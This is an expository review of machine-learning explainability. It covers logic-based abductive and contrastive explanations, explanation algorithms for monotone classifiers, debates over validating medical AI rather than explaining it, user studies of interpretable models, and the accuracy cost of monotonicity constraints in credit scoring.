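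Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even if a model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes the model perfectly, scientists have not learned how the phenomenon works. Suppose a model predicts storms from barometer readings, and an explanation correctly reports this. Barometers do not cause storms, but neither better predictions nor a more detailed explanation of the model would reveal that. Scientists would need something from outside the model, such as a theory of the weather or an experiment in which they move the needle by hand.

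Oh and Jin still think such explanations, together with outside evidence, can supply hypotheses worth testing, which is roughly what Sullivan claims for them. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks, and is mostly about researchers who present an attribution as a discovery about causes.

Other recent work disagrees about how much opacity matters. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) argues that opacity interferes with only a narrow set of scientific goals, since many models exist to predict rather than explain. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) is stricter. It allows post-hoc analysis, but holds that explanations usually depend on finding interpretable structure, and that models without such structure are better used as tools than as scientific models.

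A lender can explain a refusal without knowing what causes default, because the applicant is asking about the lender's model. But telling the applicant that saving more would make them a safer borrower is a claim about the world, which needs the kind of outside evidence that Oh and Jin describe. A monotonicity constraint may express such evidence if experts chose its direction. The explanation cannot confirm the experts' belief, however, because the constraint makes the model rate applicants as safer when they save more, whether or not the experts were right.

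## The case for exact explanations computed by logic

A statement about a lender's model is either true for every possible applicant or false, whatever causes default. Some researchers want every explanation to be a statement of this kind, with a proof. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, objects that LIME, SHAP and similar methods give no such guarantee, and mentions an explanation that fitted both a refused loan application and an approved one. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) also calls for provable explanations in lending, legal decisions and medical diagnosis, where they should be correct and contain nothing superfluous.

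Two teams started the field independently. Shih and colleagues translated Bayesian network classifiers, a type of probability model, into diagrams that a computer can search. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) instead translates a neural network into a list of constraints and gives them to a solver, a program that checks whether any input satisfies them all.

### Abductive and contrastive explanations

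An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are, and from which nothing can be removed. If the classifier κ gives case v the decision c, a set of features X guarantees the decision when

for every input x: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change could alter the decision while the rest stay fixed, again with nothing to spare. A set Y can alter the decision when

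for some input x: x_j = v_j for all j outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

An abductive explanation gives the reason a model made a decision, and a contrastive explanation gives the reason it didn't make a different one. Contrastive explanations resemble counterfactual ones, but they list only the features to change, without giving their new values.

Rudin's list of rules for predicting arrest shows how the two kinds of explanation are related. The list predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for a woman of 30 with no prior offences, and this prediction has two explanations of each kind.

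| Abductive | Contrastive |
|---|---|
| Age and prior offences | Prior offences |
| Sex and prior offences | Age and sex |

A person aged 30 with no prior offences meets none of the rules, whatever their sex, and a woman with no prior offences meets none of them at any age. The prediction for a 30-year-old woman with no prior offences could change if she had four, or if she were a man of 19.

Each abductive explanation in the table has to share a feature with each contrastive one. If an abductive explanation left out both age and sex, for example, both would be free to change, and the prediction could change with them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. A set is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it, even if another set has fewer features. Anyone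 who has all the explanations of one kind can therefore work out all those of the other.

### Why readable models need explaining too

Rudin holds that a readable model provides its own explanations. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, reply that people who read a decision tree or a rule list often get explanations that include unnecessary conditions, and sometimes get false ones.

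Suppose the lender's loan rule is a tree that first splits applicants by whether their savings are at least 10. Those with savings of at least 10 need an income of at least 30, and the rest need an income of at least 60. An applicant with an income of 70 and savings of 5 gets the loan, and the path through the tree explains the approval by "savings below 10 and income of at least 60". But the low savings did not help, because an income of at least 60 is enough whatever the savings.

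Larger trees also have paths with redundant conditions. In a tree about noughts and crosses, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev follow a path that tests five features, though two of them are enough to guarantee the prediction. A published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease has a path with 19 conditions, at least ten of them redundant. In the worst case, a path can test every feature in the model when one is enough.

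In a rule list, the trouble comes from the word "otherwise". The lender could write its rule as follows:

1. Approve if income is at least 60.
2. Otherwise, refuse if savings are below 10.
3. Otherwise, approve if income is at least 30.
4. Otherwise, refuse.

The second rule refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5. But "we refuse people with savings below 10" is false, because the first rule approves some of them. A reader can correct the statement by adding a condition that rules out each earlier rule with a different outcome, here "income below 60". The resulting explanation is always correct but often redundant.

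Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured the redundancy on public data sets, using two programs that build trees and one that builds rule lists. They took the full path or the careful reading of the list as the explanation, and had a solver remove whatever conditions it could. On the worst data set for each program, the average share of removable conditions was about 60% for one tree program, about 50% for the rule lists, and higher than both for the other tree program. Many data sets had cases with no redundancy. The solver took a small fraction of a second per case.

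These results don't refute Rudin, because an explanation with extra conditions is still true, and someone who can read the whole tree also sees how it treats other people, which no explanation of a single decision shows. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev call a model comprehensible only if a person can find, by hand, a set of features that is both sufficient and free of redundancy, which is stricter than anything Rudin asks for. They also see good reasons to use readable models, one being that a computer can explain them quickly. Their point about rule lists is stronger, because the obvious reading of a rule list can be wrong.

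*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a different problem with simple models. Even the best linear model can give weight to a feature that has no relation to the outcome but helps cancel noise in another feature. A reader who takes the weight as a sign of importance will be misled. Exact explanations do not solve this, because they describe the model and not the process that generated the data.

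### Two corners are enough

To prove that a set of feature values guarantees a decision, we would normally have to check every combination of values for the other features. Marques-Silva and colleagues showed that for a fully monotone classifier, checking two combinations is enough.

In their student-grade classifier, the score is the larger of 0.3Q + 0.6X + 0.1H (quiz, exam and homework) and R (the optional project). All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 9 earns an A. A student with marks of (10, 10, 5, 0) scores 9.5 and gets an A.

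Suppose we fix some of these marks and leave the others free. A monotone classifier then gives the lowest grade when every free mark is 0 and the highest when every free mark is 10, and any other combination gets a grade between these two. So the fixed marks guarantee an A if and only if both of these grades are A.

The algorithm frees one mark at a time. If the model's predictions at the corners still match, the mark stays free. Otherwise, the algorithm resets the mark to the student's value and adds it to the explanation.

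| Mark to free | Lowest corner (Q, X, H, R) | Highest corner (Q, X, H, R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0): 6.5, C | (10, 10, 5, 0): 9.5, A | Keep in explanation |
| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0): 3.5, E | (10, 10, 5, 0): 9.5, A | Keep in explanation |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0): 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 0): 10, A | Leave free |
| Project | (10, 10, 0, 0): 9, A | (10, 10, 10, 10): 10, A | Leave free |

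The answer is {Q, X}. With 10 in the quiz and 10 in the exam, the student gets an A whatever the other two marks are. Finding this answer took eight runs of the classifier, two per feature, whereas trying every combination of whole marks would take 14,641.

The algorithm for contrastive explanations works the other way round. All four marks start free, so the corners are (0, 0, 0, 0) with an F and (10, 10, 10, 10) with an A. It then fixes one mark at a time at the student's value, as long as the two corners still get different grades. It can fix the quiz, because (10, 0, 0, 0) gets an E and the highest corner gets an A. If it also fixes the exam, the lowest corner's score rises to 9 and both corners get an A, so the exam has to stay free. It can then fix both homework and project, which leaves {X}, meaning that a low enough exam mark alone would have kept the student from getting an A. Fixing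 the exam first gives {Q}.

Neither algorithm needs any information about the classifier beyond its monotonicity and the range of each feature. An auditor could therefore produce exact explanations of a bank's model without seeing how it works inside. However, the explanations are guaranteed to be exact only if the model is monotone, which a sample of runs cannot establish.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their exact method with Anchor, a method by LIME's inventors that looks for a short rule that nearly always gives the same prediction. Anchor ran the classifier about 1,200 times on bankruptcy data and about 3,000 times on medical data, while the exact method ran it 24 and 16 times. The explanations were about equally short. Anchor's rules had exceptions somewhere among the possible inputs in 64.1% of the bankruptcy cases and 18.8% of the medical ones. Anchor is meant only to find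 rules that hold with high probability, so a single exception does not show that it failed, but a lender would be wrong to present such a rule as a guarantee.

An explanation that is easy to find may still be long. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, therefore distinguish two properties that many people conflate. They call a model explainable if a computer can find an explanation of each decision efficiently, and interpretable if every decision has a short explanation. Trees of small depth are interpretable in this sense, while explanations of linear classifiers, rule lists and neural networks may need more features as the total number of features grows.

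Monotonicity makes a model explainable but not interpretable. In the earlier example, a lender with 20 yes/no features tosses a coin once for each combination of ten yeses to decide whether to approve it. If the toss comes out as approval, the only abductive explanation for approving an applicant with that combination is the full list of ten yeses. This explanation is exact and has no redundant parts, but it cannot justify the approval, which was decided by chance.

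### What the task costs without monotonicity

An algorithm can always find an abductive explanation by removing features one at a time and checking whether the rest still guarantee the decision. Whether this is practical depends on how long each check takes. Computer scientists call a problem easy if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They call a problem NP-hard if an easy method for it would make a huge family of other problems easy too, including many with no known easy method.

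Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, worked out how hard several kinds of explanation are to compute for different models. Their table includes earlier results. "Harder" here marks classes of problems that researchers believe are harder still.

| Task | One decision tree | Many trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that some feature values guarantee the decision | easy | hard | hard |
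| Find the fewest features whose change could alter it | easy | hard | hard |
| Find the fewest feature values that guarantee it | hard | harder | harder |
| Compute a feature's Shapley value | easy | harder | harder |

The tasks stay hard even if every tree has a small fixed size. If the number of trees is fixed instead, every task that is easy for one tree is also easy for the whole set, so a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. This does not carry over to linear models, where a vote between just two is already hard to explain.

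These results concern the worst cases within each type of model. A thousand boosted trees with a monotonicity constraint on every feature are a fully monotone model, so a check takes two runs, as it does for the grades. Monotonicity therefore helps with explanation whether or not the constraints are fair or sensible. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that researchers had known the underlying result for yes/no features since 2005.

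Marques-Silva thinks people give hardness proofs too much weight. Modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete, and in some tests exact explanations of random forests took less time to compute than approximate ones. The redundancy tests support this view for decision trees and rule lists, even though it is NP-complete to decide whether any change to the input would alter a rule list's prediction. The evidence is weaker for neural networks. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) acknowledges practical limitations for them, and the 2018 experiments found that explanations with the fewest features took far more computation than those from which no feature could be removed. Solvers also need a full description of the model, whereas the corner test only requires running it.

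*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports a common criticism that exact explanations are too rigid, because one odd input can force another feature into the explanation. The usual remedy is to require only that the explanation's features keep the decision the same with a probability of, say, 95%. But for a single decision, even finding a set with no unnecessary features is NP-hard for one decision tree. The problem becomes easy, even for neural networks, if the goal is instead to find which features usually determine the model's decisions across a whole data set. A regulator might want that information, but it would not tell an applicant why the lender refused them.

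Monotonicity also helps with probabilities. According to the 2022 paper on decision trees, such a set is easy to find for a single decision of a monotone model with yes/no features, if a computer can quickly count the ways of filling in the free features that lead to a yes.

### Full monotonicity and known ranges

The corner test requires monotonicity in every feature. Suppose the lender also refuses everyone with an income above 100, and possible incomes run from 0 to 200. An applicant with an income of 20 and savings of 12 is refused. The algorithm frees income and finds a refusal at both 0 and 200, so it drops income. It then frees savings, finds refusals at both corners again, and drops savings too. The explanation is now empty, which would mean that the lender refuses everyone, but an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 12 would get the loan.

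Most real models are monotone in only some features. Marques-Silva and colleagues conjecture that explanations are easy to compute only if a model is monotone in every feature, and they leave partial monotonicity to future work. A lender can still get a correct explanation by fixing every unconstrained feature at the applicant's value and testing the others at their extreme values. The features in the explanation guarantee the decision, but they may include unconstrained features that made no difference.

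Photographs are a harder case. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* describes a network that recognised a ladybug from a small set of pixels but labelled it a newt when a few more pixels from the same photograph were added. The paper argues that logic-based explanations are practical only for monotone or linear models. That is too strong, since they are also easy to compute for single decision trees, but it is a fair warning about image networks.

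Each feature also needs a lowest and a highest value, and these limits can change the explanation. Under the original rule, the lender refuses an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5. If incomes can reach 200, the explanation is income and savings together, because a change in either could lead to approval. If the lender sets the highest possible income at 50, the explanation is savings alone, because no allowed income would lead to approval with savings of 5. Both explanations are exact for their ranges, so someone has to justify the choice of range.

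### Several explanations and impossible people

A decision may have several abductive explanations, and the order in which the algorithm frees the features determines which one it finds. A student with marks of (10, 10, 5, 10) has two explanations for an A, the project alone or the quiz and exam together. Freeing the quiz first leaves the project, and freeing the project first leaves the quiz and exam. A lender could choose the order to avoid mentioning a feature it would rather not discuss.

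One answer is to list all the explanations. This can be hard even for monotone classifiers, since it is NP-complete to decide whether a decision has more abductive explanations than half the number of features. In practice, Marques-Silva and colleagues listed them all with one solver call per explanation and a final call to confirm that none remained. The medical cases averaged about nine explanations each, counting both abductive and contrastive ones, and nearly all the computing time was spent running the classifier.

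Exact explanations also take account of inputs that could never occur. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that outputs yes for anyone who is a woman or pregnant. For a man, the abductive explanation of a no is "man and not pregnant", because the classifier would output yes for a pregnant man. If we exclude impossible inputs, "man" is enough.

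Simply excluding them can cause a new problem. Suppose a program clears patients for an X-ray if and only if they are not pregnant. Every man is cleared, so "because you are a man" now counts as an exact explanation, although the program never uses the patient's sex. To avoid this, Cooper and Amgoud prefer the explanation that covers more people, and "not pregnant" covers all men and most women. Without this preference, the number of superfluous explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features.

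The improvement takes more computing time. For general classifiers, researchers believe that checking whether an explanation is one of these preferred ones is harder than solving NP-complete problems. Cooper and Amgoud therefore also consider explanations that need to hold only for a sample of real cases. These are easy to find, even for a black box, but they can contradict one another. For an animal classifier, one explanation might be that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young with milk, and another that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. Both hold for every animal in a sample without a platypus, but they contradict each other for the platypus, which lays eggs and feeds its young with milk.

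## The case for testing models rather than explaining them

An exact explanation can prove that a lender's rule refuses everyone with an income of 40 and savings of 5, but it cannot show whether such people tend to default. To find out, someone has to compare the model's predictions with what happens. Some researchers think this comparison matters more than either a readable model or a good explanation. In medicine, where much of the debate takes place, people call this position the "Validation View" and its rival the "Explanation View", according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

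### Treatments that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 for testing models rather than explaining them. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) set out the argument in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, though they disagree with its conclusion. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works. London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than about whether their doctor knows why. If a hospital chooses a simpler model that misses more illnesses, patients are harmed. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for that harm.

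The public may agree. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, whose members were less likely to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other areas.

A convincing theory can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it coming back. Before clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong, surgeons could have given patients a clear and sensible explanation for the operation. Monotonicity constraints often express expert beliefs that could be wrong in the same way, so a model that satisfies them still needs testing.

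### Reassurance about a single case

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations can help people judge a model as a whole, but not a single prediction. Their reason, as Cinà, Röber and colleagues summarise it in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), is that users often cannot tell whether the explanation of one case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. For example, if a method highlights part of a scan where the doctor recognises a kidney, the doctor still doesn't know whether the network responded to the kidney or to something irrelevant in the same place.

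Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that post-hoc explanations give people the false impression that they understand the black box better. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding".

Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem mostly concerns images, because in health records each feature has a clear meaning. If an explanation lists a patient's glucose level and body mass index, the doctor can consider whether a prediction based on them is sensible. The doctor might also notice that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, and decide not to trust the model for this patient. The reply is good for the tables of features to which monotonicity applies, but it assumes that the explanation describes the model correctly.

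### What people want from interpretability

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that there is a single "black box problem" to solve. Words such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property captures what people mean by them. Interpretability is also usually a means to other goals, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve those goals. A regulator who worries that a lender discriminates can compare its decisions across groups of similar applicants without knowing how the model works.

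Even a full account of how a model works may not justify its output. Pedeferri's 2021 summary of *Against Interpretability* repeats Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons fired. Pedeferri also quotes Krishnan's admission that the paper does not make a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

Krishnan's argument is a problem for anyone who defines explainability as monotonicity. Monotonicity has an exact definition, but that doesn't help if nobody can say exactly what explainability means. A lender can still defend the constraint without using the word "explainable", by saying that no applicant should lose a loan for having more savings. This states the goal directly, as Krishnan recommends, so people can argue about whether it is a good one.

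### What testing can miss

The chief reply to London is that a model can do well on past records and fail when practice changes. Validation did not reveal the faults of a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk, or of the bladder-cancer model described earlier, because the records reflected how doctors had treated those patients. A drug's effect depends mainly on the human body, which changes slowly, while a classifier's accuracy also depends on what hospitals do and what their staff write down. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, sees opacity as a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings.

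Defenders of testing can answer that a hospital should use a model only for the decision it was tested on, and keep checking its accuracy afterwards. Predicting who will die under current care is a different task from deciding who needs more care, and a trial of the second task could reveal a fault that records hide. But such a trial might harm patients before it reveals anything. Cinà and colleagues want developers to use explanations to discard medically implausible models before a trial begins. They add that trials are slow and expensive, often include unrepresentative patients, and can produce results that quickly go out of date. In their view, developers don't have to choose between testing models and explaining them.

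Testing is harder still in lending, because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate model doesn't guarantee better results for patients, since doctors may ignore it. People often reject an algorithm's advice after it makes even small mistakes, and they do so more when it seems opaque. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good. There is evidence of a gap between a model's accuracy and its benefits. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a chatbot did better than physicians at diagnostic reasoning, yet giving physicians access to it did not improve their performance. This objection is a reason to do more testing, with the doctor and the model tested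 together.

Trials can't resolve some other objections. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that even a reliable black box erodes respectful care if doctors can't explain their decisions to patients. Chan would allow black boxes only for patients in dire situations, or where a doctor can confirm the output independently, as a writer can with a spellchecker's suggestions. *"Just" accuracy?* similarly argues that fair procedures for allocating scarce medical resources require explanations as well as accurate results, an argument that could also apply to people refused loans.

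### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Experiments can test the claim that readable models help people make better decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four such experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with 3,800 people recruited online. They published their hypotheses before each one. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, usually with the help of a model.

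The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. One group had no model. The others got a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either its weights or only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, and the rounded predictions were the same for all four groups with a model, so any difference in behaviour among those groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

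Participants practised on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, so visible weights helped only when there were few of them.

People who saw the model's two weights followed it no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but the model was more accurate still, so on average they would have done better by copying its predictions.

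The last two apartments were chosen to test whether people would correct the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout, and that guessing the model's high price made it harder for people to depart from that price. They tested these ideas in the later experiments.

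| Experiment | People | Change from the first experiment | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices at typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's predictions; half the people got a warning about odd layouts | Yes without the warning, no with it |

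The fourth experiment supports the idea that the numbers distracted people. The harm appeared even when nobody had to guess the model's output, and it vanished when a short message pointed out the odd layout, so the message helped people more than the weights did.

These results favour the Validation View, because testing disproved a plausible belief about readable models. But the participants were members of the public working on one task, and a loan officer or doctor with years of practice might use the weights better. The researchers, who had time to look for the model's faults, found the traps by reading the weights, where they could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. Being able to read the weights hindered the participants, who had to judge one apartment after another.

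### Comparing kinds of explanation

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict whether an app would classify someone as over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used the number of drinks, body weight, drinking time, sex and whether the person had eaten. After each of 40 practice cases, one group got a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another group got a causal explanation, for example that he was over the limit because he drank four units. The control group learned only the outcome. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without help.

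Across both stages, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the gap between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. Guessing would give about 50%, so all three groups found the task hard. The counterfactual group was also more satisfied than the causal group and trusted the app more.

Satisfaction is a poor substitute for measured understanding. The causal group gave lower ratings than the control group and slightly more accurate answers, though neither difference was reliable. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual explanations. People were most satisfied when they thought the suggested change was feasible and would bring about the outcome. The study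 shows what people like in an explanation, but not whether they were right about the change's effect.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared the decisions of people who had no AI prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with an explanation. The prediction tended to help, but the explanation had no specific benefit. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) similarly finds that explanations did not significantly improve performance compared with showing how confident the model was.

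*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a new analysis of two experiments to show part of the reason explanations help in some studies and not in others. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when they had to detect deceptive texts, but explanations hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations contained little information that people had not already used. The analysis suggests testing people without explanations first, and then choosing explanations that supply the information they missed.

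### Explanations and doctors' decisions

Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of AI advice to health professionals, each with at least 30 participants. Of the thirteen that measured whether explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made doctors more likely to accept the AI's advice when it was wrong. In two others, seeing the explanation of a wrong answer appropriately lowered doctors' trust.

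*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another review, is more favourable. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnoses and four reported no change. But most of the studies compared doctors' performance before and after they got AI assistance, so some of the gain may come from the AI's prediction rather than its explanations. In one such study, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations.

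The same review found that explanations raised doctors' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. More trust is an improvement only if the advice is reliable, so Jackson and colleagues want researchers to measure whether doctors accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Only two of the 45 studies they reviewed took place in real clinical settings, so even the favourable results may not carry over to ordinary practice.

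Doctors may not always want an explanation. In interviews for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician said they would look at the explanation of a risk score if the score disagreed with their impression of the patient, but probably not if it matched. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues similarly suggest that software could hide a model's weights until the user asks for them. This would avoid distracting people, but a doctor who shares the model's mistake would have no reason to ask.

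### The missing test of monotonicity

None of these experiments compares a monotone model with a non-monotone one. Every model in the apartment experiments was linear and therefore monotone in every feature. The closest evidence is the older experiment in which medical experts preferred rules learned with monotonicity constraints, but it did not measure understanding.

Another training constraint has helped users. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) tested a model trained to be better suited to post-hoc explanation. Participants using the explanations to complete a task needed 8.00 steps on average, compared with 11.45 for a model without this training. They also said the explanations matched their expectations better. Monotonicity might have a similar effect, but this result can't establish that because it concerns a different constraint.

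A study of 25 people in the 2025 survey suggests a reason for doubt. People formed a better picture of an AI system when the task had fewer irrelevant features, the system's errors were less random and the boundary between its decisions was simpler. A monotonicity constraint guarantees none of these. For example, the lender that tosses a coin for each combination of ten yeses out of 20 has a monotone model, but its boundary is extremely complicated.

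The studies here therefore don't test whether people find monotone models easier to understand. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups equally accurate models, one with constraints and one without, and the same kind of explanation. They could then measure how well each group predicts the model's decisions and corrects its mistakes. The claim that a lender cannot justify refusing someone for having more savings doesn't depend on such a test, because it concerns what counts as an acceptable reason.

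The apartment experiments show why both kinds of claim need care. Most buyers would agree that another bathroom should not lower an apartment's price. The model satisfied that constraint, but its weight on bathrooms produced the errors that people failed to correct. The eight-feature model gave the total number of rooms a negative weight to allow for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. It was monotone in rooms, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought participants might have found the direction confusing or mistaken it for an error.

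## What the constraints cost in accuracy

The accuracy lost to a monotonicity constraint depends on whether the constraint is correct, how much data the developer has and which other features the model uses.

### Why a correct constraint can be free

A monotonicity constraint limits which models a developer can choose. If default risk never rises with savings, all else equal, the most accurate possible model satisfies a constraint requiring this, so the developer can still choose it. With enough data, training produces nearly the same model with or without the constraint, so accuracy barely changes.

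With little data, a correct constraint can even improve predictions. Suppose 20% of borrowers with low savings default, compared with 15% of those with high savings. A lender with records of only 20 borrowers from each group will see more defaults among the high savers about one time in four, by chance. With 2,000 borrowers from each group, this would almost never happen.

Suppose the small sample contains three defaults among the low savers (15%) and five among the high savers (25%). A model without constraints predicts these rates, so it is wrong by 5 percentage points for the low savers and 10 for the high savers. A constrained model cannot predict a higher risk for high savers, so it predicts the average, 20%, for both groups. That is right for the low savers and 5 points too high for the high savers. In a simple case like this, averaging never increases the total squared error of the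 predicted rates if the true rates obey the constraint.

Tan tested a monotone network on artificial credit histories whose true relationships were monotone. The constraint lowered AUC, which measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk, by less than 0.0017. Lenders don't know the true relationships, so they need evidence from real data.

### Five credit data sets

In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev trained boosted trees with and without constraints on five public data sets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. Both models in each pair had the same training data, test data and features, and their settings were chosen from the same options. For Lending Club, a marketplace for personal loans, the training data were loans from 2007 to 2015 and the test data were loans from 2017 and 2018, so the models had to predict the outcomes of later loans, as a real lender's model does.

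The price of monotonicity is the relative loss:

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%.

If constraints lower AUC from 0.800 to 0.792, the relative loss is 1%. Koklev also calculated the relative loss for the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. The table gives averages over the three libraries.

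| Data | Training cases | Features | Constrained features | Loss of AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 8 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 10 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 23 | 9 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 64 | 41 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 700 | 20 | 4 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The average loss of AUC was 0.9% for XGBoost and LightGBM and 0.6% for CatBoost, so the data set mattered more than the library. Koklev recalculated each loss on 1,000 random resamples of the test data to separate real losses from chance. In 10 of the 15 combinations of data set and library, the 95% interval for the loss excluded zero.

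The German data set is the smallest and gives the weakest evidence. CatBoost did 0.5% better on it with constraints, as one would expect if constraints help when data are scarce. But the test set has only 300 borrowers, and the interval runs from 1.9% better to 0.8% worse.

The Polish result should worry developers most. Only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt, and AUC can be high even when a model handles rare cases poorly. The constraints lowered PR-AUC, which focuses on how well a model picks out the rare bankruptcies, by between 13.6% and 16.4%.

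Koklev suspects that there were too many constrained features for the amount of data. That can't be the only reason, because the German data showed no clear loss with one constrained feature for every 175 training cases, and the Polish data had one for every 179. The features themselves may matter more, since the Polish ones are financial ratios, many of which presumably share the same accounting figures. A direction that makes sense for one ratio may be wrong when 63 related ratios are held fixed, as in the racing model, where a worse record raised a horse's score.

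A further test with XGBoost reversed every constraint, so that a higher income, for example, could only raise the predicted risk. AUC fell by 8.6% on average, compared with 0.9% for the correct directions, and the Brier score rose by 11.0% instead of 3.0%. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset on serious late payment, the AUC loss was 21.2% instead of 0.2%. On the Polish data, reversing the constraints made the loss only 1.6 times as large, which fits the suspicion that many of the ratios have no consistent direction once the others are fixed.

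Accuracy losses of one or two percent are small but can matter to a large lender. In Tan's study of mortgages held by Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, a gain of 0.015 to 0.021 in AUC reduced the defaulted balance by 10 to 27 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) at an 80% approval rate.

### A constraint costs at most what the feature is worth

In August 2026, Kriuk published a limit on these costs with a very short proof. For a constraint on savings, it goes like this:

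1. As noted earlier, a model that ignores savings counts as monotone in savings.
2. A developer who constrains savings can therefore still choose any model that ignores savings.
3. The best model in a larger collection is at least as accurate as the best model in a smaller one. So the best constrained model is at least as accurate as the best model that ignores savings, and at most as accurate as the best model of all.
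4. The constraint therefore costs no more accuracy than deleting savings from the data would.

In short,

0 ≤ cost of the constraint ≤ value of the feature.

If the best model has an AUC of 0.80 with savings as an input and 0.78 without it, a monotonicity constraint on savings lowers the AUC by at most 0.02, even if the developer gets the direction wrong. The result holds for any measure of accuracy and for several constrained features at once.

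A monotonicity constraint can remove all the accuracy a model would gain from using a feature. Suppose half of all applicants have no savings and always repay, while the other half have savings and always default. Any model that never favours the applicants without savings gets at least half of the decisions wrong, as does any model that ignores savings.

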